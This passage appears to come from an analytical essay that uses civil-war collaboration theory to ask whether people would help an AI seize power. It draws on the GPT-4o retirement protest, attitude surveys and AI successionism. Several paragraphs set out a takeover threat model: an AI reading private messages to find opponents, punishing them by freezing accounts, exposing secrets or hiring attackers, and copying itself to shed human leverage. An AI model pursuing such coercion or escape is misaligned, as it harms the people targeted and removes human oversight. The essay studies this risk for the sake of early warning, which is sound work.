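People have already campaigned to save an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days.

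GPT-4o could not protect these users or punish anyone for staying silent, so control does not explain why they campaigned for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety concern.

The campaign is weak evidence about a takeover, though. Posting a complaint involves almost no effort or risk, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. The protesters also didn't have to believe that GPT-4o wanted anything. Lai found that the loss of choice was an important catalyst, so some of them may have been more angry with OpenAI than fond of the model. In civil wars, anger at the incumbent also drives people to help insurgents, but it is not the same as sympathy for the insurgents' cause.

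The attached users who protested won GPT-4o six more months in ChatGPT, but OpenAI still ran the servers and retired the model on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the retirement.

### What attitude surveys could reveal

If sympathy drives control, surveys could give early warning by showing how many potential helpers there are before any of them act. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment to it* reports on a similar group, 353 people surveyed in September 2025 who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 16 percent felt very or extremely attached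 to the AI they used most, and 56 percent felt little or no attachment. Multiplying Pew's one in ten by Verasight's 16 percent suggests that about 1.6 percent of American adults, roughly four million people, are strongly attached to an AI they use for support.

A looser measure gives a larger number. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI systems, and that 31 percent of those people consider their chatbot a friend. That is about 8 percent of internet-using adults.

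Neither figure measures how many people would help an AI against other humans. Someone can be fond of a chatbot and still be horrified by the idea of an AI government. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that only 8 percent of the same 353 people said advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and supporting such rights is still far from wanting AIs to rule.

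A national survey could also miss the sympathisers who matter most. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a 2026 symposium on AI successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity, even if humans go extinct. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US government policy on AI, though some may have gone out of curiosity rather than agreement. But one believer with access to a leading company's servers could help an AI more than a million users who are fond of it, and a random sample of 1,000 Americans would probably not include anyone with such access.

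If control drives collaboration, the same surveys could be dangerously reassuring. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent held that view. Many of them might still obey an AI that was clearly winning, as the refugees in South Vietnam's camps obeyed a government they resented. Better warning signs would be that people expect the AI to win, that it can identify and punish its opponents, and that governments can't protect those who refuse to help it.

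If both matter, attitude surveys might help find the first helpers but would say little about how many people would follow them.

Even as measures of sympathy, the surveys give results that depend on the sample and the wording. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to two American samples in late 2024. In the nationally representative sample, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI and 17 percent believed that sentient AIs already existed. In a sample from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, the figures were 57 and 11 percent. A researcher who switched samples could mistake the difference for a change in public opinion. People are also more open to the possibility of AI sentience when asked about it in the abstract than in concrete scenarios, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially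 Sentient AI* (2025).

Surveys would become less reliable as an AI gained power, because respondents might fear that it could read their answers. A list experiment would offer some protection, but an AI with access to respondents' private messages might learn their views without the survey.

Researchers could test some of the predictions now with a survey experiment. They could describe an AI that is trying to take over, randomly tell half the respondents that it has a 20 percent chance of success and the other half that it has an 80 percent chance, and ask whether they would report a colleague who was helping it. If control matters, people should be less willing to report the colleague when the AI is likely to win, even if they dislike AI. If only sympathy matters, users who are attached to AI should be less willing than others, and the odds should make little difference. As with the hypothetical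 armed groups in Colombia, respondents would face no risk from their answers, so they might overstate their willingness to report.

### How far the analogy holds

Civil war data cannot settle which prediction is right. Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of control on collaboration even in human wars, and every armed group they have studied was made up of people, who need food and shelter. Comparing these groups with a dominant AI is more useful for some of Kalyvas's seven mechanisms than for others.

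Monitoring could also work for a dominant AI, and might work even better than in civil wars. An AI that could read people's messages might identify its opponents in a city where it controlled nothing else. An 80 percent chance of catching each opponent would be enough to deter even the very hostile villagers in the earlier example from Kikuta and colleagues' game. People would also find it harder to give the anonymous tips that Berman and colleagues' model relies on.

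To deter opponents, the AI would have to punish them as well as identify them, perhaps by freezing their bank accounts, publishing their secrets or paying someone to attack them. An AI without machines of its own would need human helpers to carry out violence, so its power to coerce people might depend on support it had won earlier.

Benefits could also build support for a dominant AI. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems that benefit people spread because people restore them after failures or give them more resources. Support and AI influence can then reinforce each other even if no AI intends it. The Vietcong needed control of a village before they could redistribute its land, but an AI could give medical or legal advice in places where it had no power.

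Free advice might not win the AI much loyalty, since people could use it and still vote to shut the AI down. The AI could reserve its services for supporters only if it knew who its opponents were. It might also stop needing human support. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* warns that people's leverage may weaken as AI systems become able to maintain and copy themselves, much as foreign money frees rebels from depending on villagers.

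Expectations of victory carry over to the AI case only if people think the AI would reward its helpers. Defectors in a civil war can usually see how the other side has treated earlier defectors, but nobody has seen an AI keep a promise to reward those who help it. If people thought it would treat helpers no better than anyone else, or kill everyone, B would be zero. With L still at 3, a person with no sympathy for the AI would then never help, however likely it was to win. Someone with an s of 2 would still help once the AI's chance of winning exceeded one third, so only sympathisers would help.

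An ideology could affect both expectations and sympathy. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the spread of beliefs that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Someone who came to believe that replacement was desirable would have more sympathy for the AI, while someone who thought it inevitable would expect the AI to win even without sympathizing with it.

A dominant AI may have no equivalent of the local garrison. In civil wars, villages a few kilometres apart can be under very different degrees of control because soldiers can only be in one place at a time. An AI running in distant data centres might gain the same hold over thousands of towns at once, through their phones, payments and employers. That is closer to Jentzsch and Steele's social control than to control of territory. Troops stationed in a town could protect people from the AI's human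 enforcers, but not from losing access to their money. Armies could seize the data centres, so territory would still matter in a few places.

At first, governments would control nearly all territory, police and courts. If control produces collaboration, this should favour the human side, because most people would find it safer to report the AI's helpers than to join them. If the AI later prevailed everywhere, people who hated it would have no friendly garrison to inform or flee to, so they might defect even less than villagers under firm rebel rule.

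There might also be no clear takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. If companies and ministries came to depend on many AI systems that nobody properly supervised, people would have no single ruler to help or betray, and theories about choosing between two armed groups would offer little guidance.
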